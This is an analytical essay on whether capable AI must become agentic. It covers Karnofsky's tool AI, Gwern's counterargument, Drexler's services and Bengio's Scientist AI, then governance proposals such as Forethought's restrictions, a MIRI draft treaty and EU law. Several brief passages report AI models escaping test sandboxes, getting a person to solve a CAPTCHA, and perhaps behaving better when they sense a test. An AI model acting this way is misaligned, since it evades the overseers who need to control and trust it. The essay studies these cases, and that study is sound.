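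A developer also can't rule out planning just because a program contains no search procedure. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a chess program that searches through possible moves from a neural network that proposes a good move instantly, and they describe what the network does as implicit planning learned in training.

### Karnofsky's proposal for tools

The main proposal for capability without agency came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he objected that staff at the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, assumed any such AI would be an agent.

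Karnofsky's example of a tool, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. A tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would maximise a quantity P, given data D. The tool then explains the result to a person, whereas the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought, without great confidence, that intelligence consists of separable steps like these. If so, programmers could write the part that scores actions and leave out the part that executes them.

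He also answered the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data. The tool could treat D as fixed, and if more data would help, it could tell its user what to collect and why.

*Tools versus agents* illustrates the appeal of the proposal with an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, to kill all humans or to cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would only list both, and a person reading the list would reject the first. But people can only reject dangers they notice, and a long plan might have a harmful side effect that its summary leaves out. People also tend to check a tool less carefully as they come to trust it.

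*Tools want to become agents* raises a different problem. The best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of all available resources, including the AI itself. A tool that gives honest advice might therefore recommend that its owner let it act. The owner could refuse, but would then have to accept a worse plan.

Karnofsky's two steps also aren't so easy to separate in a neural network. A coding agent's model writes a command, and a few lines of ordinary software execute it. Karnofsky was right in the sense that the developer can delete those lines, but users can write them again. A systems administrator who commented on his essay described it as normal practice to let a program act with as little human input as possible once it reliably gives the right answer.

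### Gwern's argument that capability brings agency

The best-known reply to Karnofsky is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. The "want" in the title is figurative and refers to pressures on developers and users. The broader argument that capability brings agency has three premises: valuable tasks need long chains of choices, systems that choose their own steps do better, and training systems to choose their own steps makes them pursue goals in other tasks too.

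Gwern supports the first premise by pointing out that people usually want outcomes rather than advice. A driver consults a map in order to arrive somewhere, and would often prefer a car that drives itself. Keeping a person in the process can also slow it down a great deal. If automation makes a share f of a process s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

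In Gwern's example, human oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions. Even if the software becomes infinitely fast, the system can at most double its speed. Human review can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from engines, players once added a lot by choosing among the engines' suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern writes, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, including misclicks.

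This premise is true of many tasks but not all. A trader may lose money by taking a second to decide, but a city that learns of a heatwave five days ahead has time to hold a meeting. AlphaFold and the weather models are valuable even though people make all the decisions based on their predictions. The premise is strongest for whole projects, such as running a laboratory or maintaining a large program, where a person would have to approve hundreds of small steps.

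### Do systems that choose their own steps do better?

Gwern's second premise is more surprising because it implies that agency improves even prediction. A system that can choose which data to learn from may need far less of it. Suppose a model must locate a boundary somewhere between 0 and 1, and each example shows only whether one point lies above or below it. With random points, the model needs on the order of 1,000 examples to locate the boundary to within a thousandth. If it always tests the midpoint of the remaining interval, it needs only ten, because each example halves the interval and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

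Gwern uses AlphaGo as an example of learning through action. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human Go games. It then played against itself, exploring positions that the collection didn't contain, and went from professional to superhuman strength.

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so everything a tool can do is also open to an agent. If T is the set of strategies open to tools, A is the larger set open to agents, and V(π) is how well strategy π performs, then

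max V(π) over A ≥ max V(π) over T.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it doesn't show that training will find the better agent on a given budget. Gwern acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when actions help, and that training it can take much more computation. Under the inequality, the best agent and the best tool can also perform equally well, as they would on a task where actions don't help.

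A deeper problem is that Gwern counts almost any choice as an action. His examples include the attention mechanism. AlphaFold uses it, and GNoME's network helped choose which crystals to add to its own training data, but neither pursues goals in the world. The interval-halving procedure chooses each point to test and stops when it finds the boundary. These examples show that choosing steps can improve prediction, but not that good prediction requires persistence or goals held across situations.

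The AlphaGo example also concerns how a system learns, which can differ from how people use it. A chess engine that learned by playing millions of games can still display its evaluation of a position and leave the move to the player. Developers may need to train a system as an agent to reach the highest capability, but they could still sell it as a tool. The tool's safety would depend on what the model retains from that training.

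### Does goal pursuit carry over?

The third premise is that training produces a general disposition to pursue goals. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another in which an OpenAI model thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs.

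These cases show unexpected planning and persistence. They are weaker evidence that models hold goals across situations, because in each case the model seems to have been working on its assigned task.

Kimi K2.7 Code is better evidence that persistence carries over, because training on programming tasks seemed to teach it mainly how to finish work. But a habit of finishing assigned work is different from a goal that a model brings to every assignment. A very persistent employee may still drop a project when the manager cancels it.

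In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox much less often than the less capable Mythos 5 did, which suggests that stronger skills don't always bring a stronger tendency to get around restrictions. However, Mythos 5.2 may have behaved better because it detected signs that it was being tested.

The third premise is therefore the weakest. Working habits do seem to carry over, which matters because they help with hazardous tasks as well as useful ones. But there is much less evidence that capability training by itself produces lasting goals.

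### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes an alternative picture of very advanced AI called comprehensive AI services. In this picture, general intelligence belongs to a whole collection of systems that perform tasks for people. Agents are one class of product in that collection, and AI progress doesn't depend on them.

Suppose a company wants a new drug. One AI service could propose molecules, another could predict their side effects, and a third could design the trial. People would choose among the results and decide whether to continue. If the company needed a service that didn't exist, it could use another service to develop one. Together, the services could eventually do every task that a general agent could, without any single system pursuing the company's goals over several years.

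Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research, which consists of tasks such as designing and testing networks. Developers can automate these tasks one by one, and each new system can help them build the next. Runaway progress therefore would not require an agent that rewrites itself, though many accounts feature one. By the time anyone could build a powerful self-improving agent, these automated services would already offer comparable abilities, so there would be less reason to want one.

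Drexler claims that high capability doesn't require a single agent, and some recent evidence supports this. AlphaProof Nexus, which divides the work between a general model and a specialised prover, did about as well in *Formal Conjectures* as Claude Opus 5 did with Lean, so the division didn't obviously hurt performance. Drexler doesn't claim that agents are therefore impossible or the world safe, and his report includes the risk that advanced services would help people build dangerous agents.

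Drexler also described general ability as something developers would assemble from many services, which is less convincing now that one language model can translate, program and plan. A company can still use such a model for one narrow service at a time, but the limits then come from how the company uses it, so the company can remove them without building anything new.

Services also need somebody to coordinate them. In a project with hundreds of linked steps, that is a large part of the work, and Gwern's argument about speed applies to it. A company that kept people in charge of coordination would face some delay. Drexler argues that competition gives little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. This is plausible for decisions that a board makes once a year, but much less so for the thousands of small choices in a software project.

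### Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal for capable AI without agency is "Scientist AI", which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues put forward in 2025. The system would explain the world instead of acting on it. A world model would generate theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions.

The separation lets the system answer without betting on a single theory. In standard notation, the probability of an answer y to a question x, given data D, is

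P(y | x, D) = Σ P(θ | D) P(y | x, θ),

where the sum runs over theories θ. The world model supplies the theories, and the inference machine combines their predictions according to how probable each theory is. Suppose one theory has a probability of 80% and gives a new chemical a 1% chance of causing serious harm. A rival theory has a probability of 20% and gives a 30% chance. The combined answer is 6.8%. A system that used only the more probable theory would answer 1% and badly understate the danger.

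A system that learns to predict human writing might also pick up human goals. Gwern says he considered this worry mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this by changing how the training data represent what people write. If a company claims that its product is safe, the data record that the company made the claim. The statement that the product is safe is kept separate, and the model has to estimate its probability. The model can then learn that people lie or seek power without having any reason to do so itself.

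They also require what they call consequence-invariant training. Developers may reward the model, called the Predictor, for fitting a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after somebody uses its answers. A model trained to keep users happy might learn to flatter them. Flattery would not increase the Predictor's reward, because users' reactions would not affect its training.

The 2026 paper's main result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

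P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. As an illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination.

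The bound is only as sound as those two arguments, and it was derived mathematically rather than from tests of a trained system. The paper gives requirements for converting ordinary text into the new kind of data, but no finished algorithm. It also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse accurate answers. The proposal would be more convincing if a Predictor of this kind matched ordinary models on difficult scientific questions, because developers are unlikely to give up much capability for a safety argument.

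### Different comparative strengths

Another view is that very capable systems may have some agency but will probably be much better at science than at seizing power. Evolution shaped people to cooperate, compete and control their surroundings, and mathematics came late as a by-product. People built civilisations long before they could state the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Developers could train AI in roughly the opposite order, so a system might surpass human scientists while remaining worse than an ordinary politician at gaining power.

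Existing models seem to have uneven strengths, as Anthropic's tests of protein work suggested. But history is doubtful evidence of which skills are easier. Perhaps people solved few mathematical problems early on because hardly anyone was trying.

A system's relative weaknesses also stop offering protection once it is good enough at everything. A chess grandmaster may be much better at chess than at draughts and still beat nearly everyone at draughts. This view is therefore most useful for the first systems that can do important scientific work, and less reassuring about their successors.

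### What a general agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They didn't prove the reverse, that any system with such a model must be an agent. Their proof covers simplified environments that the agent can observe fully and whose rules don't change.

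They show how to recover the model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door. An experimenter tells the agent to press it 20 times and lets it choose whether to aim for the door opening at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. If it switches from "more than" to "at most" when k reaches 6, it is behaving as if the door opens about 6 times in 20, or 30% of the time. By repeating this for other actions and situations, the experimenter can reconstruct the agent's model of the whole environment. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often and can handle longer goals.

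The theorem doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the immediate result of each action, because they can succeed without a world model. It also doesn't show that a system with a good world model must be an agent. GraphCast, for example, contains an excellent model of the atmosphere but has no goals.

Developers who work on general agents therefore also advance prediction, since a better agent must contain a better model. They can work on prediction without building an agent, but that work still produces a component that every general agent needs.

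### Does agentic skill need its own training?

The evidence suggests that agentic skill depends partly on training aimed at it, so developers may be able to partly hold it back by choosing what to train. Kimi K2.7 Code was already strong at programming, but its scores on long tasks still rose after training on them. Epoch AI's analysis of benchmarks also found a weak second component that separated agentic tasks from some other skills.

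However, a model's agentic skill spreads easily from one subject to another. Opus 5 apparently wasn't deliberately trained on cyber tasks, but its general skill at long tasks probably helped it attack simulated networks. A developer who trains a model to finish software projects should therefore expect it to become more persistent at other work too.

A fairer test would give two copies of one base model equal amounts of further training, one on answering single questions and the other on long tasks with tools. Researchers would then give both copies the same tools and the same unfamiliar project. If the first copy did nearly as well as the second, leaving out agentic training would offer little protection.

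### Adding tools to a predictor

Even a model with no agentic training can become part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues described the method in 2025: a user asks the system what to do to achieve a goal, takes the action, reports what happened, and asks again. If h is everything that has happened so far and G is the goal, the user's software picks

a* = the action a that maximises P(G | h, do(a)),

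where do(a) means that somebody actually takes action a. The predictor only supplies probabilities. The loop around it supplies the persistence and the goal.

This simple method is impractical for long tasks. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, far too many to ask about one by one. The user could instead ask, at each step, how likely the goal is to be reached if the system takes a given action and then continues sensibly. That takes only 200 questions, ten per step, but the predictor has to estimate how well the rest of the plan will go. Better prediction therefore reduces the amount of search needed. The theorem prover GPT-f used a similar shortcut when it estimated which goals it could probably prove.

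Real tasks don't come with a list of ten actions, so something also has to suggest sensible ones, which language models can already do. The general models in *Formal Conjectures* proved many more statements once they could run Lean. Those models had probably practised using tools during training, so a pure predictor might gain less. Still, they improved without being retrained before the test.

The designers of Scientist AI plan to use the same connection for safety. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely consequences, and other controls can stop the patch if the risk is too high. In the 2026 design, the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without an action. If acting raises the probability of harm from 1% to 5%, the log-odds rise by about 1.65, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 would block the action.

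The combined system is still an agent, even though one of its components isn't. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor inside an agentic system, and that the safety of such systems needs separate work. A company can enforce the guardrail while it keeps the Predictor on its own computers, but if it releases the weights, users can run the Predictor without the guardrail.

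*LLMs as a planning overhang* takes this concern further. If developers build ever better planners that don't act, the first person to turn one into an agent will suddenly have a very powerful agent. The essay therefore considers slowing work on planners and speeding up work on agents, so that the first agents are weak. This reverses the usual advice and assumes that somebody will build agents anyway. The concern also matters less if people connect each new model to tools as soon as it appears, because planners then never get far ahead of agents.

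## Who could steer the order of AI capabilities, and how

Slowing one kind of AI system and speeding up another makes sense only if somebody can change the order in which capabilities arrive. Developers can do this most directly, and governments can influence developers with money and law. Both would work against strong commercial reasons to build one model that does everything.

### Why companies build general models

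The main reason is that a company pays for pretraining once and can then sell the model for many uses. Suppose pretraining costs F, adapting the general model to each use costs a, and building a separate narrow model for each use costs b. For n uses, the general model is cheaper if

F + na < nb, or n > F/(b − a).

If F is $400 million, a is $10 million and b is $50 million, which are invented but plausible figures, the two approaches cost the same at ten uses. At 100 uses, the general model costs $1.4 billion and the separate models cost $5 billion. Some customers will also find uses that the company never paid to adapt the model for.

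Different uses can share data and customers too. Programmers' complaints may reveal that a model loses track of long tasks, and fixing this also helps lawyers. A firm that already pays for a coding assistant can let its accountants use the same model without another contract or security review. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules says general models matter for innovation because other companies can build them into many products.

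A general developer also doesn't have to guess which skill will sell. Suppose ten possible products each have an independent 20% chance of finding a market. A company that builds a narrow model for one of them has a 20% chance of success, while a company whose model covers all ten has an 89% chance of at least one success.

These reasons explain why pretraining is broad, but developers can still choose which skills to add in post-training, because each one needs its own practice tasks and a way to score them. A company that leaves a skill out loses mainly the sales that depend on it. Anthropic apparently made such a choice when it left cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training. Developers have the most freedom with skills that need specialised practice, such as writing exploits, and the least with skills that models gain in pretraining or pick up from learning to program.

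Commercial pressure is strongest for skills that developers use themselves. A company would want its models to be good at AI research even if it never sold that skill, because they could help build the next model. A government that wanted companies to hold this skill back would have to do more than compensate them for lost sales.

### Restricting a few skills and subsidising others

The most selective proposal comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Many people have suggested an international project that would carry out all frontier AI development. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a short working note from Forethought, argues that this would block the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones. The note proposes giving the project a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a compute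 threshold and aim to build AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or produce potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

Forethought considers AI research the most worrying skill because it could speed up all the others. Once AI can fully automate that research, progress would probably become extremely fast, leaving people little time to respond to whatever came next.

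A government could enforce the restriction in two ways. It could require a licence for every large training run and grant licences only to trusted companies that accept oversight and agree not to try to improve the automation of AI research. Or it could allow large runs without a licence but make it illegal to produce a system that meaningfully improves that automation. Forethought calls licensing more restrictive and the prohibition riskier.

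The difference matters because a model can acquire a skill that nobody was trying to train, as Opus 5 apparently did with software exploits. A company could promise not to try to improve its models' AI research skill, keep that promise, and still improve the skill a great deal. A rule about results would cover this case, but the company might not know it had broken the rule until training was well under way.

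A reader of the note objected that it would be hard to define clearly which AI can meaningfully do AI research. Forethought compares the restriction to the law on financial fraud, which works without a precise list of everything that counts as fraud. It adds that only a few companies can afford such large training runs, so inspectors could audit capabilities at intervals during training or even work inside the companies. This reply addresses the worry about evasion well, but it is weaker on vagueness, because most people can tell whether they are about to commit fraud, while a developer often can't tell in advance what a model will be able to do.

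The other half of the proposal is to pay for helpful capabilities. Forethought lists forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, help reaching agreements, and rapid education for decision-makers. Governments could offer grants or prizes, build the systems themselves, or promise in advance to buy access to any AI that reaches a certain standard. The hope is that narrow systems will become superhuman in these areas, as existing programs are in chess and Go, before more general or dangerous systems arrive.

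The comparison with chess is the least convincing part of the proposal. A chess program can learn from millions of games with clear results. Long-range policy forecasting and moral reasoning lack most of the conditions that have made narrow training work, especially a quick and trusted score, so developers would probably have to build tools for them from general models. The restriction would then depend on whether a general model can be excellent at policy analysis but poor at AI research, which is much less certain than whether a program can be excellent at chess but poor at AI research.

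To use a prize or an advance promise to buy, a government needs a test that shows who has earned the money. Forecasts about the next few months can be tested because the outcomes are soon known. Ethical deliberation has no such score, so a government would have to rely on grants and its own judgement of the applicants.

Forethought warns that the list of restricted capabilities might omit a dangerous one, and that third parties might fine-tune a permitted model to give it a prohibited skill. It concedes that these problems may be too difficult to solve, but argues that the benefits could justify slightly more risk from dangerous capabilities.

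### Only speeding things up

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), also published by Forethought, focuses on accelerating useful applications. It groups them into tools that help people understand what is coming, tools that help them coordinate, and tools aimed at particular risks. One coordination tool might negotiate on behalf of AI companies or countries to find alternatives to racing each other.

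This proposal needs much less separation between capabilities than a restriction does. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt assume only that people have some influence over when particular applications appear. If extra work brings a negotiation tool forward from 2029 to 2027, it has succeeded even if every hazardous skill arrives when it would have anyway. Much of that work may be done outside the model, by collecting suitable data, designing an interface or persuading officials to try the tool.

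One of their examples overlaps with the skill that Forethought's other proposal would restrict. They suggest that automating alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, could turn an impossible task into one that mostly requires enough compute. But a system that can design and run alignment experiments can probably also design and run experiments on AI capabilities. An international project could automate alignment research under its monopoly, but it would then have built the skill that the other proposal restricts.

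*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) also discusses the worry that accelerating any application might speed up AI in general. How serious this is depends largely on where the money goes. A grant for a public set of forecasting questions does little to advance the next general model, but a large forecasting contract with a company that builds general models could help pay for it, because the company can spend that revenue on anything.

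### Withholding one of three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep The Future Human*, classifies AI systems by their properties rather than their skills. He argues that nobody should build systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence until developers can guarantee that these systems are secure. He recommends "Tool AI" instead, meaning systems that people can control and that do not replace them, and claims that it could provide almost everything people want from AI.

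The proposal assumes that developers can withhold at least one of the three properties and that it will stay withheld. AlphaFold suggests that this is possible for generality, but users can easily add autonomy to a capable general model by giving it tools. A developer that wants a lasting limit would therefore do better to withhold generality or intelligence rather than autonomy, at least if it plans to release the weights.

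One of the four practical measures in *Keep The Future Human* is standardised tracking of the computing power that developers use. This could reveal large training runs, but not how autonomous the resulting models are.

### A halt that spares narrow systems

The strictest of these proposals relies least on separating skills within a general model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop progress towards AI that far exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty.

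The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from inspectors, who would see all the code and data. Smaller runs would not need approval. Models that exist when the treaty takes effect could be trained further with up to 10²³ operations. A technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and allow some of them to exceed the main limit.

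Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They limit compute instead because inspectors can measure it. Inspectors can't tell from compute which skills a model will gain, so the limit alone would slow AI development generally. The draft's exemptions and its rules on research make it selective.

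Those rules restrict work on better training methods for general models, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train outside monitored facilities. They do so because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years, since 3^4.2 ≈ 100, and could then escape inspection altogether. The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it doesn't advance general ability.

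This assumes that officials can tell research on an application from research on general methods. They usually could, but methods pass between fields, as they did from language and image research to AlphaFold. A better design for a protein model might also make language models cheaper to train. The draft partly addresses this by limiting training runs above 10²² operations to techniques on an approved list. AlphaFold 2 used less compute than that, so its developers could have tried new designs without approval.

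When nobody knows what a very large training run will produce, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would stop it unless officials had exempted it, while Forethought's restriction would let it go ahead unless it seemed intended to produce something dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept the loss of some beneficial AI because they think allowing a dangerous run could cause human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely has more reason to prefer Forethought's approach.

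### The line between general and narrow models in European law

European law already separates general models from narrow ones. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a simpler test, under which a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

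The European Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason to a greater extent than any other kind of output allows. The test is only a starting point. A model that passes it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a smaller model counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

The Commission describes several hypothetical models that are narrow even though each took 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold. A chess model and a weather model don't count as general-purpose because they don't generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that transcribes speech does generate text, but it still doesn't count if transcription is all it does well. Models that only sharpen images or compose songs don't count either.

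The table shows how the Commission's test and the draft treaty would apply to five models whose training compute was mentioned earlier. The treaty results assume that each developer started training after the treaty took effect and had no exemption.

| Model | Training operations | Passes the EU test for a general-purpose model? | Under the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | A few × 10²¹ | No | Needs no approval |
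| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Yes | Needs approval |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (proteins) | 6 × 10²³ | No | Needs approval |
| ESM3, largest version (proteins) | 10²⁴ | No | At the limit |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Banned |

The European test distinguishes the protein models from the language models, but the treaty's compute limits classify all five models by size. A large protein model would therefore need an exemption under the treaty.

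Coding models are harder to classify. The European Commission counts code as text, so a large theorem prover or coding model passes the test, and its developer would have to argue that it is narrow. None of the Commission's examples of narrow models is a theorem prover or coding model. The argument seems reasonable for a prover that only writes Lean proofs, but much weaker for a coding agent, which can automate almost any task that people do on a computer.

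The line also separates models by breadth rather than danger, so a model that only designed pathogens wouldn't be subject to the duties on general-purpose models. The law doesn't prohibit general-purpose models, but it requires their developers to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess serious risks and report incidents. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

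These duties give companies a slight incentive to build narrow models, but the commercial advantages of breadth are far larger. The European Commission says it has been able to impose fines for breaches since August 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Could developers hold back AI research skill while coding advances?

AI research skill is the hardest to restrict selectively, because much of AI research is programming. Opus 5 shows how closely the two are linked. Anthropic judges it comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research, although it was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. The table shows results on some of the tasks behind that judgement, which Anthropic ran on an earlier version of Opus 5.

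| Task | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code for AI chips | 372× | 431× | 449× |
| Speeding up language-model training | 51× | 70× | 69× |
| The same, starting from code that is already fast | – | 8.4× | 14.2× |
| Training a four-legged robot to move (score) | 24.7 | 29.6 | 31.3 |
| Writing a compiler for a new language (tests passed) | 70.4% | 85.3% | 80.9% |
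| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.68 |

Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on three of the six tasks, about as well on one, and worse on two. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up on the first task with about 40 hours of human work, and all three models exceeded that speed-up.

Most of these tasks are software engineering applied to AI. A model that can find out why a database is slow can use much the same methods on a training program. A developer might keep a model from learning some tricks for AI chips by leaving the relevant tasks and papers out of its training data. But the developer could hardly remove the general ability to measure a program, change it and measure it again without making the model worse at coding overall.

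Still, the results don't show that the two skills are inseparable. Anthropic doesn't claim to have left AI research out of Opus 5's training, and it benefited from the model's skill at it, using the model extensively in its own research before release. The results are therefore little evidence of what would happen if a company tried to hold that skill back.

Choosing a research question, noticing that a result is misleading and deciding when to give up are much less like ordinary coding. Anthropic reports that AI speeds up its engineering more than its research judgement, and that Opus 5 is not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. An early version of Opus 5 kept getting stuck in elaborate checks of its own work during the protein design project it failed to finish. A developer might therefore be able to advance coding ahead of research judgement, at least for a time.

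A rule that holds back AI's judgement but allows unlimited progress in coding could still allow a large acceleration of AI research, because faster coding speeds up research by itself. Suppose AI makes engineering five times faster but contributes nothing to judgement. By the formula for partly automated processes in Gwern's argument, research goes about 1.5 times as fast if engineering takes 40% of the time, and twice as fast if it takes 62.5%. The true share is uncertain, and waiting for experiments to run may limit the gain.

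### What a rule on AI research would have to measure

Anthropic has its own threshold for automated AI research. A model can reach it either by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 has done neither.

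A regulator could not simply adopt this method. The most important evidence is how useful Anthropic's own staff find the model, and for competitive reasons the company publishes only some of its measurements of acceleration. Acceleration also shows up only after people have used a model for a while, which is too late for a rule about training it.

Short automated tasks would be easier to inspect, but they are now too easy for the strongest models. Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two tasks in Anthropic's suite. Anthropic could once use a low score on that suite to rule out that a model could do much AI research, but a high score isn't enough to establish that it can, so Anthropic no longer relies on the suite for its decision.

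A useful rule would require at least three measurements. Inspectors would need to give the model long research projects with no obvious way to score each step, and compare its results with those of human teams. They would also have to fine-tune the model briefly on AI research, since a developer could otherwise report a skill as absent when a day of training would bring it back. Finally, they would have to estimate how much faster a research group works with the model than without it, using a controlled trial with researchers who don't work for the developer.

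Even with good measurements, somebody must choose where to set the limit. A limit on every skill that helps AI research would cover ordinary coding assistants, while one that applied only to systems able to replace human researchers completely would take effect very late.

### The arguments for and against steering

People who argue for steering assume that some wanted capabilities can arrive before hazardous ones. AlphaFold and the weather models strongly support this in their own fields. The evidence is weaker for skills that share a general model, because Opus 5's exploit skill still rose sharply, even though it lagged behind its programming skill.

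Another premise is that people can identify the capabilities to hold back before they arrive. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably, so they want a broad limit now. Their doubt is reasonable for new kinds of danger but less convincing for known ones such as cyberattacks, where inspectors can at least test a model during training and stop the training if the model approaches a threshold. The model might still pass the threshold if a skill rose quickly between two tests.

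Steering must also produce a lead long enough to be useful, though a short one may do. Suppose a hospital needs six weeks to repair its software once AI can find the flaws. If AI that can exploit those flaws arrives eight weeks later, the hospital is safe from them. Even a four-week lead would cut its exposure from six weeks to two. A lead of about two months is realistic, because Opus 5.5 followed Opus 5 after roughly that long and closed the gap in exploit skill.

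A short lead helps only where defenders can finish their work before attackers catch up. For example, designing a vaccine two months early gives little protection if manufacturing it takes a year. Scher and colleagues expect a period when AI can attack critical systems that nobody has yet secured, and they argue that attackers may have a lasting advantage with some technologies, possibly including biological weapons.

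The objection that rivals won't cooperate is strongest when one country acts alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, others would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses about general capability, and a single skill could spread faster or slower.

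Forethought replies that selective restrictions would give rivals less reason to race, because other countries would still get most of the benefits of AI. It adds that countries can gain when their adversaries have some tools, such as AI that identifies treaties both sides would accept. The claim about racing is plausible for countries that mainly want medicine and economic growth, but less so for a government that fears military inferiority, since it would most want the restricted skills.

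The international project could itself become a danger. Forethought argues that once AI automates AI research, a small lead in capabilities could become a decisive advantage over rivals. If so, whoever controlled a project with a monopoly on automated AI research would have enormous power. Other countries would need real influence over the project, or they would have good reason to start their own.

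A rival can also take a released model and add what its developer left out by training it further. Compute limits would do little to stop this. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 300 million tokens of further training. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 10¹⁹ operations, a thousandth of the level at which the draft treaty requires approval. Training a trillion-parameter model on the same number of tokens would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations, still below that level.

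European law has a similar gap. The European Commission treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its provider, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This threshold spares ordinary businesses a lot of paperwork, but a company could add a hazardous skill with far less compute.

Retraining by outsiders is a much smaller problem if the developer keeps the weights private, because they then have to steal the model or build their own. It is also less of a problem for a proposal that only speeds up helpful tools. If a rival adds a hazardous skill to a forecasting model, this adds harm only as far as the model made the skill easier to acquire, and the forecasts remain useful to everyone else.
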